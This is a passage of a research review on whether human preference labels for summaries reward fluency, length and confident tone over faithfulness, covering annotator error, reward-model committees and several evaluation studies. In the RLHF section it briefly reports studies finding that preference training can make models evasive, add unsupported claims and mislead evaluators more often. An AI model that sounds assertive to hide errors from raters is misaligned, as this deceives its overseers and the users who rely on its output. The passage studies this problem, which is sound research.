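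No published study appears to report this count for the Reddit comparisons. In a related design, *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) sorted 100 Reddit posts by whether each of two models' summaries passed AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. In some groups, only one of the two summaries passed. Annotators then said which summary had consistency problems "regardless of" fluency. Their answers show whether human judgments of consistency match AlignScore's results, but not which summary people prefer when the unfaithful one reads better.

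The nearest result on preferences comes from *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which used ratings from the same Reddit dataset. For each feature, the paper compared the number of pairs in which the preferred summary had more of that feature (C) with the number in which it had less (D). When there are no ties, the score is (C − D) / (C + D). It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the feature made no difference.

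| Feature | Score | Win rate of the summary with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the post's intent | .596 | 80% |
| Length | .257 | 63% |
| Share of hallucinated facts | −.037 | 48% |
| Fluency | −.072 | 46% |

The win rates are correct only if Oh and colleagues left out pairs tied on the feature, as they did when language models were the judges. If so, labellers chose the summary with the smaller share of false facts only 52% of the time. That figure doesn't account for other differences between the summaries, so labellers may care more about faithfulness than it suggests. For example, they might choose a longer summary because it covers more of the post, even though it has more errors.

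The fluency result is the opposite of DecipherPref's, probably because the two teams measured fluency differently. Oh and colleagues used UniEval, a trained scorer that rates fluency from 0 to 1, and counted any difference, however small, as making one summary more fluent. DecipherPref had GPT-4 answer a yes-or-no question, which distinguishes two summaries only when one passes and the other fails. The claim that labellers choose fluency over faithfulness therefore depends partly on how fluency is measured.

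The labellers' instructions may also matter. In WebGPT, another OpenAI dataset, people compared answers to questions for factual accuracy and usefulness. The score for hallucination there was −.139, so the answer with the smaller share of false facts won about 57% of the time. The texts and the task were also different, so the instructions may not fully explain the result.

### A regression on the differences

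Logistic regression can use all the pairs, not just the conflicting ones, and can separate qualities that tend to occur together. For two summaries of the same post, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first wins})}{P(\text{second wins})} = \beta_1\,\Delta\text{faithfulness} + \beta_2\,\Delta\text{fluency} + \beta_3\,\Delta\text{length}$$

where each Δ is the first summary's value minus the second's. This is again a Bradley-Terry model with summaries as players, but now the strength of a summary depends on all its features at once. Each coefficient gives the effect of one difference while the others stay the same, so a feature earns no credit merely for appearing in winners.

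Suppose that being faithful adds 0.8 to the log odds that labellers choose a summary, and each point on a fluency scale adds 0.5. If a faithful summary scores two points lower on fluency than an unfaithful one of equal length, its log odds are 0.8 − 1.0, or −0.2, and labellers choose it 45% of the time. Fluency outweighs faithfulness once the fluency gap exceeds 1.6 points. A developer would want to know this trade-off before training on the labels.

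*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) describes a general way to estimate how much each feature of a response matters to people. A language model rates each response on several features, the researcher puts the ratings on a common scale, and then fits a logistic regression to the differences in ratings between responses. Hosking and colleagues also regressed overall quality scores on types of error. But no published regression on the Reddit labels seems to include faithfulness, fluency and length together.

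Such a regression would still need good measurements. Random mistakes in the faithfulness labels tend to shrink β₁, and if faithful summaries are usually fluent too, part of the missing effect would show up in β₂. Careless fact-checking could therefore make careful labellers seem to care mainly about style. If fluency and faithfulness almost always occurred together, the regression could not estimate their separate effects precisely, and only the pairs in which they conflict would be informative.

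Judging by evidence from other tasks, length is the most important feature to control for. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports a regression of people's ratings of AI responses that controls for the prompt, the model that wrote the response, and the response's position on the screen. Length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation (standard error 0.31), compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. These were conversational responses, whose length can vary more than that of the short Reddit summaries.

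In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, winning answers were also longer. Preference was negatively associated with scores on the dimensions most important for safety, in both short and long cases. This shows that preference and accuracy can move in opposite directions, and the Reddit averages give no reason to rule this out in other settings. However, the association doesn't prove that people disliked accuracy, and medical answers are very different from Reddit summaries.

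### Selecting comparisons by agreement

A model can learn different things from the same pool of labels, depending on which comparisons a developer selects. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) made four training sets of 2,000 from Reddit comparisons with more than one annotator: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and a random sample. In one comparison from the dataset, 22 annotators split 11 to 11, while in another all 22 chose the same summary.

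They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. To see what each model had learned, they compared its scores with expert ratings of news summaries in the SummEval dataset. Consistency in SummEval means factual agreement with the source, so it corresponds to faithfulness. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order.

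| Training set | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | .75 | .35 | .67 | .51 |
| Balanced range | .35 | .54 | .64 | .74 |
| Random | .69 | .47 | .76 | .60 |
| Lowest agreement | .29 | −.13 | .27 | .09 |

The model trained on high-agreement comparisons tracked faithfulness best, while the one trained on the balanced set tracked coherence and relevance best. This fits the DecipherPref estimates if annotators agree most readily on large differences in quality, such as between a summary full of fabrications and a sound one. Gooding and Mansoor think high agreement comes from such differences. The model trained on low-agreement comparisons did poorly on every quality, probably because many of those labels were close to random.

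However, the random and balanced sets had similar levels of agreement, as they acknowledge, yet their consistency correlations were .69 and .35. This suggests that the choice of 2,000 examples, or chance variation in training, has a considerable effect apart from the level of agreement. It may also explain part of the gap between .75 and .35. A model can also reach a high correlation without checking facts. ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts word pairs, ignores the source and still reached .59.

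Gooding and Mansoor recommend training on a range of agreement levels. The reward model trained on the balanced set best predicted held-out human choices, and a summariser trained with it achieved the highest ROUGE scores. A developer who wants faithful summaries might choose a different training set, because neither measure is designed to assess faithfulness, and the held-out choices came from the same pool of annotators as the training labels.

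### Checking labels against a committee of reward models

Measuring agreement between annotators can't reveal mistakes they share, so some researchers have turned to outside models. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, using eight reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. Each model scored both replies in a pair, and the team counted how many models gave the higher score to the reply the human had chosen.

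All eight committee members agreed with the human label in 37% of comparisons, and four to seven agreed in another 37%. Only one to three agreed in 19%, and none did in 7%, so about 26% of the labels had little or no support from the committee.

To find out who was right, Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 40 comparisons from each of these groups, with the option to answer that both replies were good or both were bad. The less the committee supported the original label, the more often these annotators rejected it. The team then examined the cases where all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, and attributed 64% of them to plain human error. In one of these errors, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original labeller chose the reply that just suggested board games again.

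The method seems useful for catching such slips, though 40 comparisons per group give only a rough estimate of how common they are. It is less useful for detecting bias. If eight models each made independent mistakes on a quarter of comparisons, they would all oppose a correct label only about once in 65,000 times. They unanimously opposed 7% of the labels, so either many of those labels were wrong or the models tend to make the same mistakes. The new annotations suggest that many of the labels were wrong, but the people who made them may share the original labellers' habits.

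Reward models learn from preference data, so if that data favours long or fluent text, the whole committee will too. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge a possible gap between their models and what people want, and using several models removes only the biases they don't share. If labellers missed the six months in summary B and the reward models had learned from labellers who miss such things, all the models would agree with the wrong label. A better committee for summaries would consist of tools that compare the text with its source. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) built one from two automatic factuality measures in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They applied the measures to pairs of nearly identical summaries so that differences in style would not affect the result.

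## Whether a confident tone hides errors from annotators

To learn why labellers prefer one text to another, a researcher needs a separate judgement of what is wrong with each text. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers how good a set of texts was and another group what errors the texts contained. They then changed the tone of the texts to see whether people reported different errors.

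### Overall scores and ten kinds of error

The first experiment used 900 texts from four language models and from human writers. Each responded to a request to summarise a news article, write a product description from a specification, or answer a how-to question. Crowdworkers saw two responses to the same request at a time. One group scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other group answered yes or no to ten questions about errors: whether the response was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant, badly formatted, factually wrong, inconsistent with the request or inconsistent with itself, whether it refused a reasonable request, and whether it claimed to do things a chatbot can't do. A news summary that is unfaithful to the article is inconsistent with the request, because the request contains the article.

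To relate the scores to the errors, Hosking and colleagues used Lasso regression. It predicts each overall score by starting from a baseline b and subtracting a number of points for each error. In its usual form, the method chooses the weights w that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\Big(s_i - b + \sum_j w_j e_{ij}\Big)^2 + \alpha\sum_j |w_j|$$

Here s is the score of response i, and e is 1 if the response contains error j and 0 if it doesn't. The last term penalizes large weights, with α set to 0.01. It pushes weak or poorly supported weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of errors that help predict the score.

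Six of the ten error types had a nonzero weight. Refusal lowered scores most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller effects. When Hosking and colleagues left out each error type in turn, the other weights barely changed.

The four errors with zero weight were also the rarest, so the result doesn't show that raters tolerate them. If the yes-or-no marks entered the formula unscaled, the penalty alone would lower the weight of an error found in 1% of responses by about one point. It would lower the weight of an error found in 6%, about the rate for factual errors, by only 0.2. Crowdworkers marked refusals in about 2% of responses, so the penalty probably lowered the refusal weight by about half a point, and that weight was still the highest. The true gap between the weights for refusals and factual errors may therefore be wider than the regression estimate.

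Like a single preference label, a small weight for factual errors doesn't show whether raters missed the errors or didn't mind them. Neither the error checkers nor the people giving overall scores seem to have had long to check facts. The error checkers received £0.60 per pair of responses. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical checker probably spent less than three minutes reading the request and both responses and looking for every type of error. People giving overall scores got half as much per pair. Random mistakes in the error marks would also shrink the weights, as they would in a regression on summary pairs.

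The instructions also matter, because they told raters to imagine sending the request themselves and say how happy they would be with the response. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets a refusal has reason to be very unhappy. OpenAI's Reddit labellers, by contrast, had accuracy on their list of things to consider, so these weights may not describe their choices.

The error checkers also gave overall scores, which correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors first changes how people judge quality. That is plausible, but the stronger correlation could also arise because the same person marked the errors and gave the score. Someone who dislikes a response may score it low and also find more errors in it, even if the checking had no effect on the score.

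### What the agreement figures can show

The agreement of 0.64 on factual errors comes from a random subset of 200 pairs, in which five people marked each response. It was the lowest figure for any error type, and the highest was 0.94, for refusals. However, both figures use Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends heavily on how often people mark an error. For a yes-or-no question, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of responses marked "yes". This estimate of chance agreement is low when errors are rare, even though people who rarely mark anything will mostly agree by leaving responses unmarked.

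If two people ignore the text and each mark just under 16% of responses at random, they agree 74% of the time and AC1 is 0.64. If they each mark 3% at random, AC1 is 0.94. Hosking and colleagues give error rates only after combining several people's answers, so their figures don't show how far the agreement exceeded what random marking would produce. The crowdworkers surely recognised refusals, but an AC1 of 0.64 is weak evidence that they could recognise factual errors.

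### Responses to a different request

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one response in a pair with the same model's response to a different request. If the library notice were followed by the summary "The Park Street pool will reopen on Monday", the summary would be irrelevant to the notice and inconsistent with it, but it could still be true, and it wouldn't contradict itself.

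Crowdworkers scored these misplaced responses below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. They correctly marked the misplaced responses as less relevant and less consistent with the request, and did not find them more repetitive or badly formatted. But they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although the instructions were to judge facts "regardless of what the request said" and to look them up on Wikipedia or Google.

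Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an impression of a response, which then influences their answers to specific questions about it. According to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), psychologists have also found that statements seem more truthful when they are easier to process, so evaluators need to separate the effects of good writing from factual correctness.

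The crowdworkers may also have misunderstood the categories. A reader who judges truth by the notice could call the sentence about the pool factually wrong, and "contradicts itself" is easy to confuse with "contradicts the request". Under either explanation, a mark in the factual-error column doesn't reliably indicate a factual error.

### Cautious and assertive versions

The second experiment changed the tone of the responses directly. Five models produced 1,500 responses to requests from the same three tasks, sometimes with a hidden instruction. One instruction was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if the model didn't know the topic. Another was to write authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well. A third was to use simple words, and a fourth was to use complex, technical language. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality, marked errors, and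 rated how assertive and how complex each response was.

Telling a model to sound unsure could also change how many errors it makes. To estimate the real error rates, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 responses themselves for each error type. The table gives the percentage of responses with each error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, authors |
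|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowdworkers marked inconsistencies at 58% of the authors' rate in cautious responses but only 13% in assertive ones. Their rate was about a quarter of the authors' for both simple and complex language, so the gap seems to vary with tone but not with complexity.

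The authors' columns are based on only 300 responses across five instructions, or about 60 for each, and fewer without the refusals. Their percentages for factual errors match 6 of 48 cautious responses and 14 of 57 assertive ones. The crowd's percentages seem to cover all of the roughly 300 responses per instruction, since some of the crowd's rates for other errors are too low to come from 60 responses.

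For factual errors, the gap between authors and crowd widens from 5 points in cautious text to 22 in assertive text. This 17-point increase has a standard error of nearly 8, so it is probably not due to chance alone. For inconsistencies, the gap widens by 11 points with a similar standard error, which could be due to chance. The crowd's own rate of marked inconsistencies, which is estimated more precisely, fell by 6 points from cautious to assertive text. That is about three standard errors, and the authors' checks give no evidence that the real rate also fell.

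Most of the evidence comes from the cautious responses. The gap for factual errors differs by only 6 points between assertive text and text written with no instruction about tone, which is less than one standard error. The experiment therefore gives more support to the claim that people report more errors in hesitant text than to the claim that extra confidence hides errors.

Crowdworkers can report more errors without finding more, and the published rates don't show whether they marked the same responses as the authors. If the authors were right about the assertive text, crowdworkers marked so few responses that they must have missed at least nine in ten of those with factual errors. In the cautious text, they could have caught more than half of the responses with errors, or the hesitant wording could have made them suspicious of sound responses. Comparing the two groups' labels for each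 response would show which happened.

The instruction also raised the cautious group's refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Those refusals may have fallen mainly on harder requests, leaving easier ones in the comparison, though Hosking and colleagues say that including refusals doesn't change their conclusions much. Cautious responses tended to be shorter too, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

Another weakness is that the authors served as the experts. They expected tone to matter, and hiding the instructions could not hide the tone of the responses. If they looked harder for errors in confident text, they would have widened the gap. The fall in the crowd's marks doesn't depend on the authors' judgement, but the claim that real errors did not also fall does depend on it.

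### Assertiveness, quality and RLHF

Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness raises quality ratings or good responses simply sound more assertive. This is harder to resolve because they asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" a response was as a single item, and a well-supported answer can be persuasive without sounding forceful.

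The correlation was probably also higher than it would be for everyday responses, because the experiment deliberately included text from models pretending to be ignorant. These responses got the lowest quality scores and widened the range of both ratings. The two features also overlap, since raters judged simple language less assertive, so the separate correlations don't isolate the effect of each feature.

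If people score confident text higher, RLHF might teach models to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues offered preliminary evidence for this. At the same level of quality, raters found Meta's Llama 2 13B more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The models differ in size and training data, and the Llama prompt included instructions to be "helpful, respectful and honest" and to avoid several kinds of harmful content. Both models had also learned from human preferences in some form. Two of the three authors worked at Cohere, which is another reason to want an independent test.

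A better test compares the same model before and after RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) did this and found that responses earned the top satisfaction rating more often after RLHF. On questions meant to test political neutrality, unverified claims rose by 4.2%, which fits the idea that RLHF encourages models to make unsupported claims. But "weasel words", vague phrases that avoid a firm commitment, rose by 9.8%, so training for approval can apparently make a model evasive as well as assertive.

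*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that evaluators on a question-answering task misjudged 42.9% of a model's answers before RLHF and 58.5% after it. This is strong evidence that training can make errors harder to catch, but RLHF changed more than the tone of the answers.

### Later tests of hedging

More recent experiments change only the expression of confidence, which avoids many of the problems with the hidden instructions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. They scored the answers with five reward models. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

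The two versions of each answer make the same claim, so differences in factual content can't explain this result. Human dislike of hedging is a likely source, since reward models learn from preferences, though the underlying language models may have contributed. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier finding that reward models gave hedged statements negative scores and scored plain statements above emphatic ones. This fits the table above, where cautious text differed most from the rest. Reward models seem to penalize doubt but give no extra reward for emphasis.

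The size of the bias may depend on whether people compare texts side by side or judge them one at a time. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) used a language model as the judge. When it chose between two equally correct answers that differed only in style, it picked the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. When it judged answers one at a time, its accuracy was 99.8% and tone made no meaningful difference. Their pilot had suggested a large penalty for hedging in single answers, but the penalty mostly disappeared after they repaired faulty templates and added quality checks.

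If human labellers behave similarly, tone would matter most when they see no other difference between two texts but must still state a preference. A labeller who misses the wrong duration in one library summary might treat it as equal to a faithful one and pick whichever sounds more certain. Datta and Baitalik tested a machine, so there is still little evidence of this in humans.

### Summaries alone

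Hosking and colleagues pooled their three tasks and did not report the effect of tone on news summaries separately. If each task supplied a third of the responses, they checked only about 20 summaries per instruction. An inconsistency rate of 15% would then mean three summaries, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. A separate analysis of the summaries would have been too imprecise to show whether a confident tone hides errors in them from annotators.

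The pooled result could overstate or understate the effect on summaries. Annotators judging summaries can check claims against the article without a web search, so they may rely less on tone than annotators judging answers to how-to questions, who have no such source. But rereading a long article takes time, and annotators may see little reason to do it when the summary sounds confident.

A summary's tone can also be inaccurate. The library notice says that the council "expects" the work to take six weeks, so a summary that says the work "will take six weeks" is slightly unfaithful because it is more assertive. A summary that says the library "may close" on 3 March is also unfaithful, because the notice is definite about the date. An instruction to sound assertive can therefore introduce errors as well as hide them, and a labeller who prefers the plainer wording may be rewarding accuracy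 about the closing date but an error about the length of the work.

Evidence from summarisation supports the broader idea that a good overall impression can outweigh a specific error. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied datasets in which each summary has a single label, faithful or unfaithful. Library summary B has one wrong sentence and one correct one, so it scores 0 under the strict rule that every sentence needs support, but its sentences average 0.5.

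Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence, then compared the dataset labels with the lowest sentence score and with the average. The labels correlated better with the average for all five judges on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. A judge's mistakes could favour the average, because a single false alarm brings the lowest score to zero. The team therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and found the judges accurate enough for a valid comparison.

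They also found that all five judges had flagged a sentence in between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the dataset. A human reviewer checked a sample containing 78 flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Some of these errors were leftover website text, which a reader might reasonably ignore, but others were invented details or distorted events.

The correlations don't prove that annotators average, because annotators who apply the strict rule but miss some bad sentences could produce similar ones. If they noticed each bad sentence only half the time, a summary with one bad sentence would pass half the time, and a summary with three would pass one time in eight. The labels would then follow the number of errors, much as an average does. Such misses are common in at least one other dataset. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations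 Using LLMs* (2025) found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent.

Neither study of summaries varied tone, and no published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Hosking and colleagues' experiment with people judging summaries. A direct test would plant a known error, such as the six months in summary B, and write the rest of the summary in either a confident or a hesitant style. It would also need error-free summaries in both styles. If people marked more errors in the hesitant versions whether or not an error was there, the hesitant tone would be making them more suspicious but no better at finding errors.

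## How well annotators find unfaithful sentences when asked to look

A labeller who picks summary B of the library notice either missed the wrong duration or noticed it and still thought B was the better summary. If the labeller noticed the error, more careful checking won't change the choice. The developer has to change the question, perhaps by telling labellers to reject any summary with a false statement, or by collecting a separate faithfulness label and deciding later how much weight to give it. If the labeller missed the error, a stricter rule won't help, because the labeller will still believe B is faithful. That labeller needs more time, a narrower task or help from other readers.

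Several studies have asked annotators to judge only faithfulness. Fluency and coverage are not supposed to affect these judgments, so most errors should come from annotators failing to notice unfaithful sentences.

### Ninety-six summaries of short stories

Malin and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for assessing faithfulness. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable it is. They collected 32 amateur stories from two Reddit forums, most of them less than a page long, and had three language models summarise each one, producing 96 summaries of about 140 words each. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now well behind the best systems.

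The researchers first compared annotators from two online marketplaces. Four people from each marketplace judged whether each summary was faithful, and a summary passed if at least three accepted it. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, passed 97% of summaries. Freelancers from Upwork passed 64%, and the researchers themselves passed 45%. The Upwork and researcher figures match the paper's later results for the 33 summaries by older models, so the comparison probably covered only those. In the final labels, only 8 of the 33 are faithful.

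Subbiah and colleagues then compared three ways of labelling all 96 summaries:

- Three Upwork freelancers marked each sentence as consistent with the story, inconsistent or mere commentary, and explained every "inconsistent" mark. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. This produced over 500 sentence-level labels.
- Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they settled on one answer. All three had initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries.
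- GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, under an instruction to always find one. Three other freelancers read the list and then judged the whole summary.

For the final labels, the researchers accepted every error that they or the sentence annotators found. They checked by hand the errors found with GPT-4's help and threw out the false ones. By this standard, 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful.

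| Who judged, and how | Agreement, corrected for chance | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 42% | none, by definition |
| Researchers, whole summaries | 0.27 before discussion | 43 | 28% | none, by definition |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 50 | 17% | 15 |

The annotators who agreed with each other most also missed unfaithful sentences most often. Agreement on sentences is not strictly comparable to agreement on whole summaries, but many researchers would have accepted labels with an agreement of 0.85 as correct without further checks.

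Some of the missed errors are obvious once someone points them out. In one story, the narrator prepares a Valentine's Day dinner, kills his guest and eats her heart. According to ChatGPT's summary, he prepared the meal for her. The sentence annotators missed this error, although the guest remarks that there is only one plate. In another summary, a man rejects and insults the main character, but in the story it is his husband who insults her. Only the freelancers who had GPT-4's suggestions caught that error.

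The true miss rates could be higher or lower. All three groups may have missed some errors, and two groups that rejected the same summary may have found different faults in it, so the share of individual errors missed could be higher. But some of the 60 cases depend on interpretation. One story leaves the reader to infer that a stray dog has mistaken the word "tomorrow" for its name, and the researchers judged a summary unfaithful because it calls the dog Tomorrow. An annotator could notice that and reasonably decide not to flag it.

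Subbiah and colleagues also graded each unfaithful summary by how hard it was to detect. In the sentence annotators' labels, a case was easy if all three had marked the same sentence and hard if only two had. Older models' unfaithful summaries included 9 easy cases and 6 hard ones, and newer models' included 5 easy and 15 hard. The samples are small, but better models plausibly leave fewer obvious mistakes. The final labels instead count a case as easy if all three groups found it, and by that test 40 of the 60 are hard.

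Help from a language model can make annotators worse at finding unfaithful summaries. Of the 33 summaries by older models, 25 were unfaithful. Four freelancers who judged whole summaries unaided found 12 of these. Another four, who first read a critique written by Claude, found 9 and wrongly rejected 3 faithful summaries. With GPT-4's lists, annotators found more errors but also accepted some that weren't there. In one case GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling a character the victim of a curse, because the curse had named her father. The annotators agreed, although the character says that the curse condemned her to her present life.

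Incomplete labels also affect tests of automatic checkers. The best checker in the study split each summary into claims and had GPT-4 verify them one at a time. Measured against the sentence annotators' labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was 67%. The researchers' own judgements scored 69% against the same labels, so the checker looked about as good as the researchers. Against the final labels, the checker scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The 86% is inflated because the final labels include everything the researchers had flagged, but a developer with only the sentence annotators' labels would have had no sign of a gap.

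### Experts and crowdworkers

Mechanical Turk workers also did badly in an earlier study of news summaries, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Five workers and three experts rated 16 models' summaries of 100 articles, scoring coherence, consistency (that is, faithfulness), fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The workers' average scores were almost uncorrelated with the experts' scores.

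Agreement within each group did not reveal this. Corrected for chance, it was 0.49 among the workers and only 0.41 among the experts in their first round. The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 after they reviewed the scores on which they differed widely. They could see each other's scores during this review, which Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled them towards the average.

One article in the set is about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. The table shows the average scores for three summaries of it.

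| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, workers | Fluency, experts | Fluency, workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but repeats the word "camera" three times | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The experts took three points off for the factual error, while the workers took off less than half a point. The workers gave their lowest consistency score to the accurate but clumsily repetitive summary. Hosking and colleagues also saw one kind of flaw affect ratings of another when their crowdworkers marked misplaced responses as factually wrong.

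The near-zero correlation may overstate the problem for faithfulness. Fabbri and colleagues did not report a separate correlation for consistency, and the experts gave most systems an average consistency rating above 4.8. When nearly every summary scores close to 5, small random differences in the workers' ratings can hide any real relationship.

### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

Long summaries are harder to check. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% included no human evaluation of them. Of the 44 papers that included one, 37 had annotators judge the whole summary at once.

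Krishna and colleagues compared that practice with a finer one on 120 summaries. Some summarized the plots of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words, and others summarized biomedical articles of about 3,100 words. The researchers split each summary at conjunctions and punctuation into units that were often single clauses. Three annotators judged whether the source supported each unit, and the faithfulness score was the share of units they accepted. Summary B of the library notice might split into "The Harbour Road library closes on 3 March", "for six months of roof repairs" and "Readers can return books at Mill Street without late fees". An annotator who caught the error would score the summary 2 out of 3.

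The table shows how much the annotators' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Judged whole | Judged by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Part of this improvement comes from averaging. The average story summary has 227 words and perhaps 20 clauses. If annotators made independent mistakes on a tenth of the clauses, their scores would typically vary by only about 7 points, because the mistakes partly cancel out. The whole-story ratings also came from an earlier project with different annotators. A smaller spread helps when comparing systems, which both methods ranked in the same order, but annotators can still agree on a wrong score.

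Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues looked at what would happen if each annotator judged a random half of them. These scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between 0.78 and 0.89, but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%.

Checking only part of each summary works for estimating a system's overall error rate, but it is risky for deciding whether one summary is faithful. If a summary has a single false clause and three annotators each judge a different random half, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them checks that clause. Krishna and colleagues note that partial checking may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. They didn't consider this a concern in 2023 because systems then made so many errors.

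They also ran a small test with planted errors. They altered 50 clauses in human-written story summaries by swapping a name or reversing a statement, then adjusted the surrounding text so that the summary didn't contradict itself. Annotators judged these and 50 unaltered clauses, and were right 93% of the time. Even if every mistake was a missed error, they missed only 14% of the altered clauses.

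That figure is far below the 42% in the study of short stories, for several likely reasons. Swapped names and reversed statements are cruder than most mistakes a good model makes. Half of the clauses were false, so annotators had reason to be suspicious. They could also focus on one clause at a time.

Highlighting the relevant source passages made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 92% whether an algorithm or the researchers chose the highlights. Highlights sped up the first few judgements on a summary, but after that annotators knew the story well enough to do without them. Most annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source anyway.

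### Checking a summary against a fixed list of facts

Another way to make judgements more consistent is to fix in advance what annotators look for. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, did this for coverage. They broke each reference summary into atomic content units (ACUs), which are single facts with just enough context to make sense alone. Crowdworkers then checked whether each fact appeared in a model's summary. The score is the share of facts present:

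$$f = \frac{\text{number of ACUs found in the summary}}{\text{number of ACUs in the reference}}$$

Writing the units for one reference took two to five minutes, but researchers could reuse them for every new system. The Mechanical Turk crowdworkers, who had passed a qualification test, reached a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.75, which suggests that they can do careful work if the question is narrow enough.

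For comparison, Liu and colleagues had workers from the same pool rate summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 under looser instructions. In one version, workers read the article and rated how well the summary captured its key points. In another, they rated how good the summary seemed without seeing the article. Agreement was 0.22 with the article and 0.35 without it.

Workers ranked the 12 systems almost identically whether or not they saw the article, with a correlation of 0.926 between the two sets of average scores. Both sets favoured longer summaries, correlating with length at 0.875 when workers saw the article and 0.833 when they did not. After adjusting for length, the ratings made with the article had almost no correlation with ACU scores (−0.093).

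Liu and colleagues infer that annotators' general preferences influence judgements meant to depend on the article. In a small case study of four annotators, each person's ratings with the article correlated at 0.404 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.188 with other people's ratings with the article. These figures are rough because each annotator had rated only about 20 examples and may have remembered their earlier scores. Systems that write well may also choose their content well, which would produce some correlation even among careful annotators. Correlations at the level of individual summaries were also weaker, at 0.526, so the article had some influence.

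The ACU method avoids most of this, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose a reference for the library notice yields five facts: the library is closing, it closes on 3 March, the reason is roof repairs, the work will take six weeks, and readers can return books at Mill Street. Summary B gets the duration wrong but contains the other four facts, so it scores 0.8. Summary C, which is short and entirely faithful, contains three and scores 0.6. B's error lowers its score no more than omitting the duration would have. If B also claimed that the council would add a café, it would still score 0.8, because annotators look only for facts on the list.

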